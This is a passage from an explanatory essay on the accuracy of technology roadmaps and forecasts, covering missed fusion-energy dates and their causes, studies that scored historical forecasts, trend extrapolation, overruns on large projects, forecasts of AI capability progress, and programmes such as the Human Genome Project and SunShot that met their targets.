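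In *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (1999), Robert Conn, a fusion researcher who sat on a government review panel in 1980, attributes the missed dates mostly to events outside fusion. He recalls that the 1973 oil crisis helped raise the magnetic fusion budget from about $30 million a year to over $300 million by the end of the decade. By 1983 the price of oil had collapsed, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, believed that government should pay for long-term research and industry for demonstrations.

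The next table compares two of the 1976 budgets with what the programme received. The figures for actual funding come from the two audits and from Stephen Dean, whose history of the programme appears below. They are approximate because the conversion to 1978 dollars uses a general US price index.

| Fiscal year | Path III | Path II | Actual | Actual as a share of path III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $430m | $291m | $330m | 77% |
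| 1981 | $648m | $386m | $310m | 47% |
| 1983 | $715m | $389m | $320m | 45% |
| 1990 | $746m | $613m | $180m | 24% |
| 1996 | $852m | $571m | $120m | 14% |

A later presidential panel found the same decline, estimating that US fusion spending peaked at over $700 million a year (in 1997 dollars) and had halved by 1990, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In 1996 Congress cut the budget by about a third and told the Department of Energy to concentrate on science, with no schedule for a power plant. Congress never repealed the old goal, and the U.S. Code (2024) still commits the country to a demonstration plant at the turn of the twenty-first century.

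### The case that money was the problem

Stephen Dean chaired the task force that wrote the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, a non-profit foundation. He is hardly neutral, but he makes the strongest case for the funding argument. Dean (2004) writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the Act's provisions "were never implemented". The United States built only the first of the series of tokamaks in path III, and after TFTR it never built another major machine on the path to a power plant.

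The same thing happened in the 1990s. In 1990 an expert panel proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, assuming that the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996 and that the department would build a new tokamak. Congress provided $244 million in 1996, and the department never built the tokamak. Dean thought that if it had, researchers would probably have achieved ignition, a plasma that keeps itself hot, by 2004. In 1998 the leaders of US laser fusion research presented their own roadmap, with a decision on a demonstration plant around 2023, but they did not get the money for it either.

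On this view the 1976 planners were right. They predicted that if research was funded at an arbitrary level, the country might never get a fusion plant. The government chose something close to that, and the country has no fusion plant. Research that was funded produced results. Dean reports in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002) that by the mid-1990s tokamaks had produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, about 100 million times as much as 20 years earlier. A review panel had declared fusion ready for engineering development in 1980, but in his view "a weak-willed government" had since refused to manage and pay for it. Joe Gavin, a former head of the aircraft maker Grumman, told Dean that a 20-year effort to develop fusion might take 25 or 30 years, but a 50-year effort would take at least 50.

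The plan's funding condition was never met, so the 1998 date counts as neither a hit nor a miss. But an electricity company deciding in 1976 whether to count on fusion needed to know how likely the plant was to exist in 1998, and that depended partly on how likely the funding was. The programme's managers received 7% less than they had requested in 1977 and 28% less in 1978, and in 1979 they told GAO that they would not meet the dates in path III. From that record, anyone reading the 1990 and 1998 roadmaps could have expected funding to fall short again.

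Path III needed about twenty consecutive years of generous funding, and Conn's history makes that look even less likely. In his account, scientific success never produced a large, lasting rise in the budget. Every such rise followed an outside event such as an oil shock.

### Dates missed while budgets were rising

The funding defence is weaker for breakeven. The auditors found that in the 1950s people in the field predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1970 officials told Congress they would prove magnetic fusion scientifically feasible by 1980. In 1973 they said they were slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 the date had moved to the mid-1980s, and by 1983 the department hoped for 1986.

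The early slips happened when fusion research was better funded than it had ever been. Funding from 1974 to 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years. The date for scientific feasibility was 1981 on all four paths that had dates, II to V, so it did not depend on choosing an expensive path. In 1979 the programme was still receiving more than path II called for.

TFTR was a little late. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, a slip ratio of about 1.3 for the 1976 date. Officials blamed tight budgets for part of the delay. But its operators did not burn deuterium and tritium until December 1993, and its best result was 10.7 million watts of fusion power from about 40 million watts of heating. The Joint European Torus in England did better in 1997, with 16 million watts from about 24 million. Dean describes these conditions as "approximating" breakeven and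 Conn calls them equivalent to it, but strictly, both machines fell short. Measured from 1973, with 1979 as the planned date, the slip ratio for breakeven in a tokamak had reached 4 by 1997 and was still growing.

The rivals to the tokamak did worse. Conn reports that discouraging results led the government to reject a large theta pinch and close that line of research. The department spent close to $400 million on a mirror machine in California, then cancelled the programme as soon as the machine was ready to run. It could not afford to operate both the mirror machine and TFTR, and smaller mirror machines had performed below expectations. The 1976 planners had always meant to drop some approaches, so these closures don't prove the plan wrong, but they do show that a funded approach could fail for scientific reasons.

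GAO concluded in 1979 that parts of fusion were still basic research, and that it was too early to assume anyone had identified all the problems. A year earlier, a government working group had complained that both the magnetic and laser programmes were trying to move ahead too fast, without properly assessing their existing results. If that was right, more money might have produced larger machines before anyone knew how to design them. GAO did accept that money mattered. To protect physics research, managers had cut the reactor engineering budget by 22% in 1977 and 33% in 1978, which would have delayed a power plant even if the physics had gone perfectly.

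The same officials told the auditors that commercial reactors would supply significant amounts of energy sometime between 2025 and 2050, a much more cautious forecast that could still come true.

### ITER

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is meant to release 500 million watts of fusion power from 50 million watts of heating, which would show that a tokamak can far exceed breakeven. The idea came out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the partners spent two decades designing the machine and arguing about it. Dean attributes their failure to start building in the 1990s mostly to money. The United States left in 1998 and rejoined in 2003. In 2002 the remaining partners hoped to choose a site by the end of the year, but the project did not have an agreed site until 2005.

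In November 2006, seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed the agreement to build ITER. The agreement legally commits them to supply the project's parts, so ITER is a fairer test than the 1976 plan. Its governing council or managers have issued four main schedules.

| Schedule set in | First operation | Years away | Slip ratio if it starts in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
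| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | not yet known |

Every schedule put first operation nine or ten years in the future. The engineers knew far more about the machine in 2024 than in 2006 and had built much of it, yet the estimated time remaining had not shrunk. We would expect this pattern from the planning fallacy if planners never learned from the project's record, although the managers responsible for the 2024 schedule said they had included more realistic allowances for problems.

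The definition of "first operation" also changed. Under the 2016 schedule, operators would have made a brief plasma in a partly finished machine and then spent years installing the rest, whereas under the 2024 schedule they start with a more complete machine. The date for burning deuterium and tritium, which is ITER's purpose, moved less, from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2035 in the 2016 schedule and 2039 in the 2024 schedule. If the 2039 date holds, the slip ratio is about 1.7 for the 2010 forecast and 1.2 for the 2016 forecast.

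Construction and organisational problems caused most of ITER's delay after 2006. The partners supply parts instead of cash, so factories on three continents have to make pieces that fit together to within millimetres. Inspectors found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sections did not match well enough to weld, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had corroded and cracked. The French nuclear regulator held up assembly, and the pandemic closed factories. Plasma physics has caused little of the delay so far, because ITER has not yet run with a plasma. Any surprises like those tokamak researchers met in the 1970s and 1980s would come after 2034.

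### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion had a wealthier backer, the US nuclear weapons program. When the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons designers needed other ways to study thermonuclear explosions, and the government agreed to build the National Ignition Facility at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Conn points out that Livermore had asked for such a laser for years without success. In 1999 he expected the facility to begin operating between 2006 and 2008. The laboratory finished it in March 2009, at a cost of about $3.5 billion.

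Its 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder through holes in the ends and heat the inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule hanging in the middle. As the surface flies outwards, it drives the rest of the capsule inwards and compresses the fuel. If the implosion is round enough and fast enough, the centre ignites and the burn spreads through the surrounding fuel.

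In 2004 Dean reported that the National Ignition Facility's backers were aiming for ignition around 2010. The official campaign that followed set a deadline of September 2012. The laser worked and the experiments were funded, but the capsules did not ignite. The best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from well over a million joules of laser light. Livermore achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, with 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of light. The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Energy* credits this result with renewing interest in laser-driven power plants.

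Measured from 2004, the slip ratio is about 3. Measured from March 2009, when the laser was ready and physics was the main problem left, work planned to take three and a half years took nearly fourteen, a ratio of 3.9. Older forecasts missed by much more. In 1975, officials told Congress that laser fusion would reach breakeven in fiscal year 1978. It took about 47 years instead of three, a slip ratio of roughly 16, even by the usual measure for laser fusion, which counts only the light that reaches the target as input.

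The 2012 deadline relied on computer models that predicted ignition, but the models were wrong about at least two things. They misjudged how evenly the X-rays would push on the capsule. Laser light scattered off the plasma inside the cylinder, and crossing beams passed energy to one another, so the X-rays pushed unevenly and squashed the capsule out of shape. The models also underestimated the damage from tiny flaws. The film that held the capsule in place and the tube that filled it with fuel left marks on its surface. These marks grew during the implosion and let capsule material mix into the hot centre and cool it.

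Physicists had known for decades that this second kind of problem was possible. In 1979 GAO described how microscopic ridges and depressions on a pellet could spoil its compression, and noted that nobody had tested the theory at higher energies, where new problems might appear. The new laser delivered around 30 times as much energy as Livermore's previous large laser, Nova, which routinely delivered about 60,000 joules, so the modellers were extrapolating a long way. The researchers succeeded after switching to diamond capsules, redesigning the cylinder and laser pulse, and using more energy. They found most of these improvements by experiment.

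Ignition is still a long way from a power plant. The laser drew about 300 million joules from the grid for its successful shot. The auditors wrote in 1979 that a commercial plant would need to fire about ten pellets a second, each releasing over 20 times the energy the laser put in. The facility reached 1.5 times in December 2022 and about 4 times in a shot in April 2025, and it fires at most a few times a day.

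### How much of the delay came from money?

The causes differ from one milestone to the next.

| Milestone and planned date | Slip ratio | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration plant, 1998 | at least 2.3 | Money: nobody built the machines leading up to it |
| TFTR's first plasma, 1981 | 1.3 | Construction and money |
| Tokamak breakeven, late 1970s | at least 4 by 1997 | Physics, then money |
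| ITER's first operation, 2016 | 2.8 on the 2024 schedule | Construction and organisation |
| Laser ignition, 2012 | 3.9 | Physics |

The first row is the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows what would have happened on path III if Congress had funded it. The other rows allow a rough guess. The planners expected the demonstration plant about 22 years after 1976. If the whole programme had slipped as little as TFTR, the plant would have opened around 2005, and lack of money would account for most of the delay since then. If the programme had taken twice as long as planned, the plant would have opened around 2020. If it had taken three times as long, close to the ratios for ITER and the National Ignition Facility, the plant would have opened around 2042, and the world would have no fusion plant today even with full funding.

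The later steps would probably have slipped more than TFTR did, because they would have been larger machines with more unsolved problems. TFTR was an experiment that its builders mostly knew how to construct. The demonstration plant would also have needed walls that could survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to make its own tritium, and equipment reliable enough for an electricity company. Lack of money alone very likely explains why the United States did not try to build a fusion plant by 1998, but it is doubtful that a fully funded programme would have succeeded by then.

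The causes also affect one another. A delayed machine costs more because its staff must be paid for longer, and a missed date makes the next funding request harder to defend. Dean writes that Congress was impatient with ITER's delays when it made the deepest cuts in 1995. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history of four decades of budget decisions, found that uncertainty about how long fusion would take was a recurring theme. Optimistic dates may have helped fusion win funding in the 1970s and later contributed to the cuts.

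### The dates people give now

Public plans for a first power plant now range from the 2030s to after 2050. In October 2025 the Department of Energy published a fusion roadmap that aims to help private companies put fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. Like the 1976 plan, it depends on money that Congress has yet to provide. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US programme's budget was $763 million in 2023, which is about $210 million in 1978 dollars, or half of what path III required in its first year. Britain plans to build a prototype plant at West Burton by 2040, and in 2025 its government promised £2.5 billion over five years. European researchers published a roadmap in 2012 that aimed for fusion electricity by 2050. They planned to use results from ITER to design their demonstration plant, and when ITER was delayed they moved the plant beyond 2050.

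Private money is the largest change since Dean wrote. By mid-2025 investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies, whose target dates are much earlier than those of the public programmes. Some of those dates have already passed. Helion said in 2021 that its next machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it began operating the machine only at the end of that year. It has a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

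Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more informative record because it published its steps in order. In March 2018 the company and its university partners allowed three years to develop a powerful new superconducting magnet, and planned to have SPARC, a tokamak designed to pass breakeven, running by 2025. They tested the magnet successfully in September 2021, for a slip ratio of about 1.2. They missed the 2025 date for SPARC, and by January 2026 they expected to switch it on in 2027. If they do, the slip ratio for first operation will be about 1.3, the same as for TFTR, but SPARC would still have to reach breakeven.

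## How often do technology forecasts come true?

A new roadmap may not resemble those for chips or fusion. Several research groups have checked dozens or hundreds of old technology forecasts across many fields. The hit rates they report range from 14% to about 80%, largely because they scored the forecasts differently. About half or more of forecasts usually count as correct if the predicted event only had to happen by some distant year, but only about a third do if it had to happen close to a stated date.

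### Did it happen at all?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the innovations had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

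Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) finds good evidence that they meant 90–95% would come true. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have given each item on the main list a chance above 83%.

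About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. According to Albright, forecasters did better in computing because it was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel. Ten senior Army technologists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast earned a full score if, by 2020, at least one country had a system that had passed its qualifying tests (technology readiness level 8), was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average score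 was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

Several of the study's choices made high scores easier to get. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge. A technology could arrive any number of years early and still count, and one of the 1996 forecasts was for a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had. The list also includes two pairs of opposing forecasts. For example, one forecast says that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another says that no air or ground platform will have laser weapons, so the judges were almost bound to find one of them right. Kott and Perconti point out a bigger gap in the study, which did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them.

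Japan has the largest record of technology forecasts. Since 1971 its government has run a national survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect hundreds of developments to happen over the next 30 years. The survey uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Expert panels reviewed the first five surveys, which covered 4,320 topics, and judged that about 70% had come true at least partly (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). In a later review of 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, the share was also about 70% (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*).

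The table shows how reviewers judged each survey's forecasts about 20 years later, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The success rates depend heavily on whether "partly" realized forecasts are counted.

| Survey | Reviewed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
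| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Some topics were not yet due after 20 years, so these figures understate the final record. The fall from 28% to 10% may partly reflect a change in the questions. Later surveys asked more often whether something would be explained or become widely used. Reviewers find wide use hard to judge and often settle on "partly".

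The reviewers could be generous in calling a forecast "partly realised". In 2009 they listed 13 topics from the 1992 survey as more than five years early, and all 13 were only partly realised. These included artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process and an explanation of how people age, applied in anti-ageing therapy.

The reviewers never compared predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine. The 70% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the dates, but some individual topics give evidence about it. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to 1999, 2002, 2007 and finally 2023 (taking the earlier date where two panels answered). Each survey put it 14 to 17 years away, much as ITER's first operation was always nine or ten years away. Cloning, by contrast,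 came earlier than expected. In a survey carried out just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015.

Yokoo partly blames the survey method for misses like the one on cloning, because reporting the median answer hides the views of the few experts who foresee a breakthrough. Asking the experts a second time mostly makes them agree more. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round drew the predicted dates closer together and made them two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics.

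### Did it happen on time?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, measured how accurately forecasts predicted dates. They had checked about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, but only 14% of longer ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later.

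Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, covering subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of those 435 (35%) were hits. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Early and late errors were again equally common.

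Forecasts based on numerical trends came true 48% of the time, and those based on expert judgement only 16%. These figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the subject being forecast. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, and half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly.

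Mullins also found that forecasts did not become less accurate as they looked further ahead, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 and 36% beyond 20. The rule helps distant forecasts, since one made 30 years ahead can miss by nine years and still count. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep decline, after excluding forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. The two studies used different documents, and neither settles whether accuracy declines with distance.

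A larger uncertainty is that Mullins could not establish what had happened for over 40% of the 761 forecasts he judged clear enough to assess. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all the unchecked forecasts were misses, to 63%, if all were hits.

### Why the hit rates differ so much

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate or average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Happened by 2000, in the judges' average opinion | 45% |
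| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System available by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| Japan's 1992 survey | 1,149 | Realised by 2009, fully or partly | 68% |
| The same survey | 1,149 | Realised by 2009, fully | 10% |
| Fye and colleagues, over 10 years | part of about 300 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |

The two rows for Japan's 1992 survey cover the same experts, topics and outcomes, but the score falls from 68% to 10% when the judges give no partial credit. A safety plan that needs a finished technique should use the lower figure, because a partly realised lie detector may be useless.

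Vague wording gives judges this freedom. Gordon and Helmer predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Vagueness can also cause a forecast to be judged a miss. Gordon and Helmer also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant.

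How people choose which old forecasts to check probably raises the scores further. Muehlhauser found that the people connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasts seem never to have gone back to check them. That leaves the choice to outsiders, and people remember the forecasts that look clever. The novel that Kott and Perconti used was one of these, since they remark on its "uncanny accuracy". Japan's record suffers less from this problem because the reviewers checked whole surveys.

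The difficulty of the forecasts varies too. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. A study could allow for this by comparing each forecast with a simple alternative, such as continuing the past trend, but Muehlhauser found that this is rarely possible with old forecasts. Most forecasters didn't give probabilities either, so nobody can tell whether they expected a 50% hit rate. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little from the historical record about whether long-range forecasting works. That seems right for comparing forecasters or methods, but the record still gives some reason to distrust precise dates, since neither study that scored them found a hit rate above 50%, even with a generous margin of error.

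In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists in the relevant technology were no more accurate than other people.

### Extrapolating a trend

A forecaster can also ignore expert opinion and extend a curve. There are two common versions. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

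cost = *A* × e^(−*mt*),

where *t* is time and *m* is the rate of improvement. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*b*),

where *x* is everything produced so far. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Nagy and colleagues compared these and other formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. *Forecasting technological innovation*, which tested 62 technologies in the same way, also found that production predicts prices better than time does. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows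 exponentially. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes *B* × e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost falls by the same amount each year, plus or minus a random shock that never fades. If the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data (a different *m* from the one above) and looks *τ* years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is about

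*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, brings together a decade of work on models of this kind.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with *K* = 0.15. The central forecast for 15 years from now is 22% of today's cost, and the typical error is 0.15 × √(15 + 225/20), or 0.77. That gives a range of about 10% to 48% of today's cost, with roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the actual cost. At a pace of 0.10 a year, an error of 0.77 puts the forecast date off by nearly eight years in either direction. The 30% rule allows a 15-year forecast to miss by only four and a half years, so this one would be a hit a little under half the time, even though the model is exactly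 right. Some of the misses in the studies above may therefore be bad luck.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts from experts and from statistical models of past trends against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies, including solar panels, wind and nuclear power. The experts' ranges were too narrow, and the models' ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. In almost every case, both kinds of forecast underestimated progress.

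Extrapolating a trend requires a number that people have measured the same way for many years and that has improved fairly steadily. Cost per watt qualifies, and so did circuit size until the names of chip generations stopped matching their dimensions. The method doesn't work for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether anyone has ignited a fusion capsule. Even a steady trend can break, as processor speed did in 2004, and researchers may see no warning in the earlier data.

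### How late and how expensive are large projects?

The data on projects is much better, because planners write down budgets and opening dates in advance. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, has collected records of more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The table gives cost overruns for some of the project types in the book.

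| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Information technology has the most extreme tail of cost overruns. The worst 18% of projects overran by an average of 447%, which adds 80 percentage points to the overall average. Since that average is only 73%, the other 82% of projects must on average have come in slightly under budget. Someone who had worked on four or five such projects might believe that they usually go to plan, and then work on one that costs more than five times its budget.

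Delays are also skewed by extreme cases, though less than cost overruns are. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) found that eight in ten of the 245 large dams they studied were late. The dams took 44% longer than planned on average, with a median of 27%. They went 96% over budget on average, but the median was only 27%. In an earlier study of 1,471 information technology projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one in six ran about 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule.

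Most of these projects were finished and used existing technology. Research programmes are likely to have a worse record because they can also fail when the idea doesn't work. The laser fusion campaign's slip ratio of 3.9 would be an outlier among dams, but it is less surprising for a project that depended on untested physics.

### How have forecasts of AI done?

Early AI researchers made the same kind of error as fusion researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 39 years instead of ten, so the slip ratio was about 3.9.

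More recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI test scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%.

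In a larger test in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts about risks to humanity, with some questions on AI. It scored the early answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The experts did better, at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

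Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern of revision. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, in a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, the date was 2047. It is too early to check either forecast, but forecasts without a consistent bias should not usually shift by 13 years in a single year.

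Forecasts made after this run of surprises look less biased. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked several hundred people to predict AI's progress in 2025. The results, published in early 2026, showed that they were roughly right about test scores but underestimated leading AI companies' annual revenue, which reached about $30 billion rather than the expected $16 billion or so. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 that describes very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In February 2026, two of its authors estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

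Recent forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, while project planners have overestimated how quickly they would finish, but neither pattern holds for technology in general. Fye and colleagues found no bias toward early or late forecasts, and neither did Mullins. The same people can also err in both directions. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress also overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by 2024.

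One likely reason is that a forecast about a test score comes true when any laboratory in the world reaches that score, while a project is finished only when all its parts are ready. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of reaching the score this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, so people who judge by the typical laboratory will predict too late a date. In a project, many small risks of delay add up to a large one, so people who judge by the typical part will predict too early a date, as in the planning fallacy.

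Steinhardt's forecasters also answered a question closer to safety, about how well image classifiers would handle images altered slightly to fool them. They expected the best system to classify about 70% of such images correctly by June 2022, and the actual figure was about 67%. This was the only one of their four questions on which progress was slower than forecast.

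## Which roadmaps were met, and what set them apart?

Comparing programmes that met ambitious dates with others that missed theirs may show what to look for in a new roadmap, which average hit rates don't. The cases here are the Human Genome Project, the US push for cheap solar power, two US car programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation computer, quantum computing, chips and fusion. The programmes that met their dates all began with a method that already worked, while the others had no such method for their hardest steps.

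### Two programmes that finished early

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its leaders told Congress it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. They finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by NHGRI, the US institute that helped lead the work. The schedule slip ratio was about 0.83.

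Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, and by 1990 they had machines that did part of the job, but they needed to do it far faster and more cheaply. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* records that the Human Genome Project's leaders revised their first five-year plan after three years because of unexpected progress. In October 1998, having met the major goals of the next plan, they brought the completion date forward to 2003, according to *1998*, an entry in the project's online timeline. Competition may explain some of the hurry, since in May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter had announced that a private company would sequence the genome within three years.

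The project's definition of "finished" also helped. It required fewer than one error per 10,000 letters but allowed gaps wherever existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. In 2003, nearly 400 gaps remained and about 8% of the genome was still unread. Researchers did not publish an essentially complete sequence until 2022, and measuring to that date would give a slip ratio of about 2.1. The looser definition was reasonable because the gaps contain few genes, but it excluded the parts of the genome that nobody yet knew how to sequence reliably.

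In 2011 the US Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative to make solar electricity competitive without subsidies by 2020. This meant cutting prices by about 75%, with a target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large solar farms, according to the department's *The SunShot Initiative’s 2030 Goal*. Its solar office had a budget of roughly $200 million to $300 million a year. Solar farms reached the target in September 2017, according to the department's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017), for a slip ratio of about 0.7. The measure was hard to game because it excluded subsidies and assumed the average climate of Kansas City, according to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*, so nobody could meet the target just by building in a desert.

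Smaller systems did less well. The Department of Energy's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade* reports that the cost of solar power fell from 28 to 6 cents for solar farms, from 40 to 11 for businesses and from 52 to 16 for homes. The later goals for businesses and homes were about 7 and 9 cents, according to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*, so both were still well short in 2017. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) credits the early success largely to cheaper hardware. Hardware makes up less of the cost of a rooftop system, where sales, permits and labour matter more. Panels also trade on a world market, and much of the fall in their price would probably have happened without SunShot, so the programme may not have been the main reason its target was met.

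### Two attempts at a new kind of car

In September 1993 the US government and the three big American carmakers formed the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. They aimed to build by 2004 a production prototype of a family car that went up to 80 miles on a gallon of petrol, three times as far as the sedans of 1994, and cost no more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003), the federal government spent about $250 million a year on related research, and the industry estimated its own spending at about $800 million.

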